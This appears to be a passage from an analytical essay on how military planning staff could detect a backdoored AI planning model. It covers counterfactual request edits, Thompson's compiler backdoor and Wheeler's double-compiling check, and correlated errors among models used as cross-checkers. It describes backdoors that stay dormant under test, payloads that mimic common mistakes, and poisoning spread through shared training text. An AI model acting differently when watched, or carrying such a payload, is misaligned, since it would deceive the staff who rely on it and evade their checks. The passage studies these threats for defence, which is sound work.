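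The model may also respond differently to an exercise than to a real request. One of the Sleeper Agents backdoors depended on a marker that announced deployment, and a subtler one could depend on whether a request looks real. An invented port on a real coastline might then be enough to switch the payload off. The staff can check for this by also changing something that could not matter, such as the name of the officer who signed the order. If that changes the recommendation too, the model is reacting to the edit itself or is unstable. If the test computer shows that the request is an exercise, perhaps because it lacks the usual databases, the payload will not appear in any version. It is safest to rerun logged requests inside the system the staff actually uses.

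### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

The second method, asking an independent model, has a precedent in computer security. A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. Developers often use one version of a compiler to build the next.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to hide a backdoor in a compiler. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. A second alteration recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations back. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source, and every later version would still contain them, even though someone who read all the source code would find nothing. Thompson noted that a compiler's mistranslation is a "bug" if it is accidental and a "Trojan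 horse" if it is deliberate, although the resulting program is the same.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that Henry Spencer had proposed in 1998. The tester needs a second compiler that he has good reason to believe does not contain the same sabotage. The check has three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect's "parent", the compiler that supposedly built it.
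2. Use the result to compile the suspect's own source code.
3. Compare the final executable with the suspect, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 will differ from the original parent because the two compilers translate differently. But both are translations of the same source code, so they should behave alike and produce identical output in step 2. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints 2 + 2 with two compilers, where the executables differ but both print 4. He proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means the suspect corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers, and it exposed the one that was deliberately corrupted. The trusted compiler can be slow and limited, and an attacker has to subvert both compilers to escape detection.

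That last advantage carries over to planning models, but the exact comparison does not. Two sound models seldom write identical plans, so a difference between plans proves much less than a mismatch between executables. A model also has no source code that a person can read. The nearest equivalent is its training data. Wheeler's method doesn't detect malicious instructions in source code, which someone still has to review. Similarly, comparing two models could miss a planted goal if both learned it from the same poisoned pages.

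### Programs and models that fail together

The main objection to relying on a second model comes from an experiment on human programmers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs, on the assumption that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 1984 test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more.

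Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the published failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed involved programs from both universities. In one, programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs may share faults like this because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

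Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show that N-version programming never works. When the method's supporters objected, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures.

AI models show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. Of the programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the first tests, and their failures clustered on the same difficult geometry, often across different agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were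 wrong.

| What the researchers compared | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 27 programs by students, shared failures in a million tests | 1,255 | about 126 |
| 48 programs by AI agents, shared failures in a million tests | 429 | about 115 |
| 71 language models, same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 349 language models, same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |

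Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

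Comparing several answers still helps. Ron and colleagues found that majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

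Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine his method, because he is looking for a deliberate alteration, which is very unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. The argument partly applies to plans. If two uncompromised models share an innocent mistake, they agree, and the staff gets no false alarm. But officers may take the agreement as proof that the plan is good. An opponent could also choose a payload that imitates a mistake other models commonly make, and the second model might well agree with it.

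Poisoned training data shared by several models is a more direct threat. Commercial models probably learn from many of the same web pages, and Ron and colleagues list shared training text as one possible reason for their agents' shared failures. Poison could also spread through text that models write. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, a preference spread this way between different companies' models, though ordinary training data may contain too little model-written text for this to happen.

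Comparing two models' plans is less informative if the models may share a backdoor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two clean models disagree on 20% of close decisions, and a clean model disagrees with a triggered one on 70%. A disagreement then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 3.5, and an agreement multiplies them by 0.375. Now suppose there is an even chance that the second model has the same backdoor, and that two triggered models disagree as often as two clean ones. The expected rate of disagreement with a triggered model falls to 45%, and the multipliers become 2.25 and about 0.69, so agreement is much less reassuring.

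A staff could lower that chance by choosing a second model that finished training before the suspected poisoning began, or one trained on a smaller, vetted body of text. Either model would probably be weaker.

### What a disagreement can and cannot tell the staff

When two models recommend different routes, either could have been tampered with. More likely, neither was, and one lacks a fact or gives more weight to speed. A third model could break the tie, but the outvoted model may be the only one that detected a problem.

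The staff learns more by combining the two methods. It can take a request on which the models disagree, change one detail at a time, and give every version to both. If the opponent's navy is a good reason to avoid the sea, both models' plans should shift towards the road when the request names that opponent. If only one model's plans shift, and only when the request names a particular port, the staff can investigate how that model responds to the port's name. The cause could still be innocent, such as an old report about that port in the model's training data.

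The check also works less well when the planning model is much stronger than the model that checks it. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

Suppose a planning model picks the better of two routes 90% of the time, a checking model does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 42% of plans, and the planning model would be right in about six of every seven of those cases. Officers would soon learn to ignore the checker. If the checker were also right 90% of the time, the models would disagree on only 18% of plans, and each would be right in half of those cases. The weaker checker would also catch less sabotage, because it would object only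 60% of the time when a payload made the planning model choose the worse route.

A weaker model that could not have written the plan can still check narrower questions, much as Wheeler's trusted compiler only has to compile one program correctly. It might compare a loading time with the port's records or recalculate a convoy's fuel. These checks would help against a false figure, but not against a planning model that gets every figure right and gives slightly too little weight to the expected casualties.
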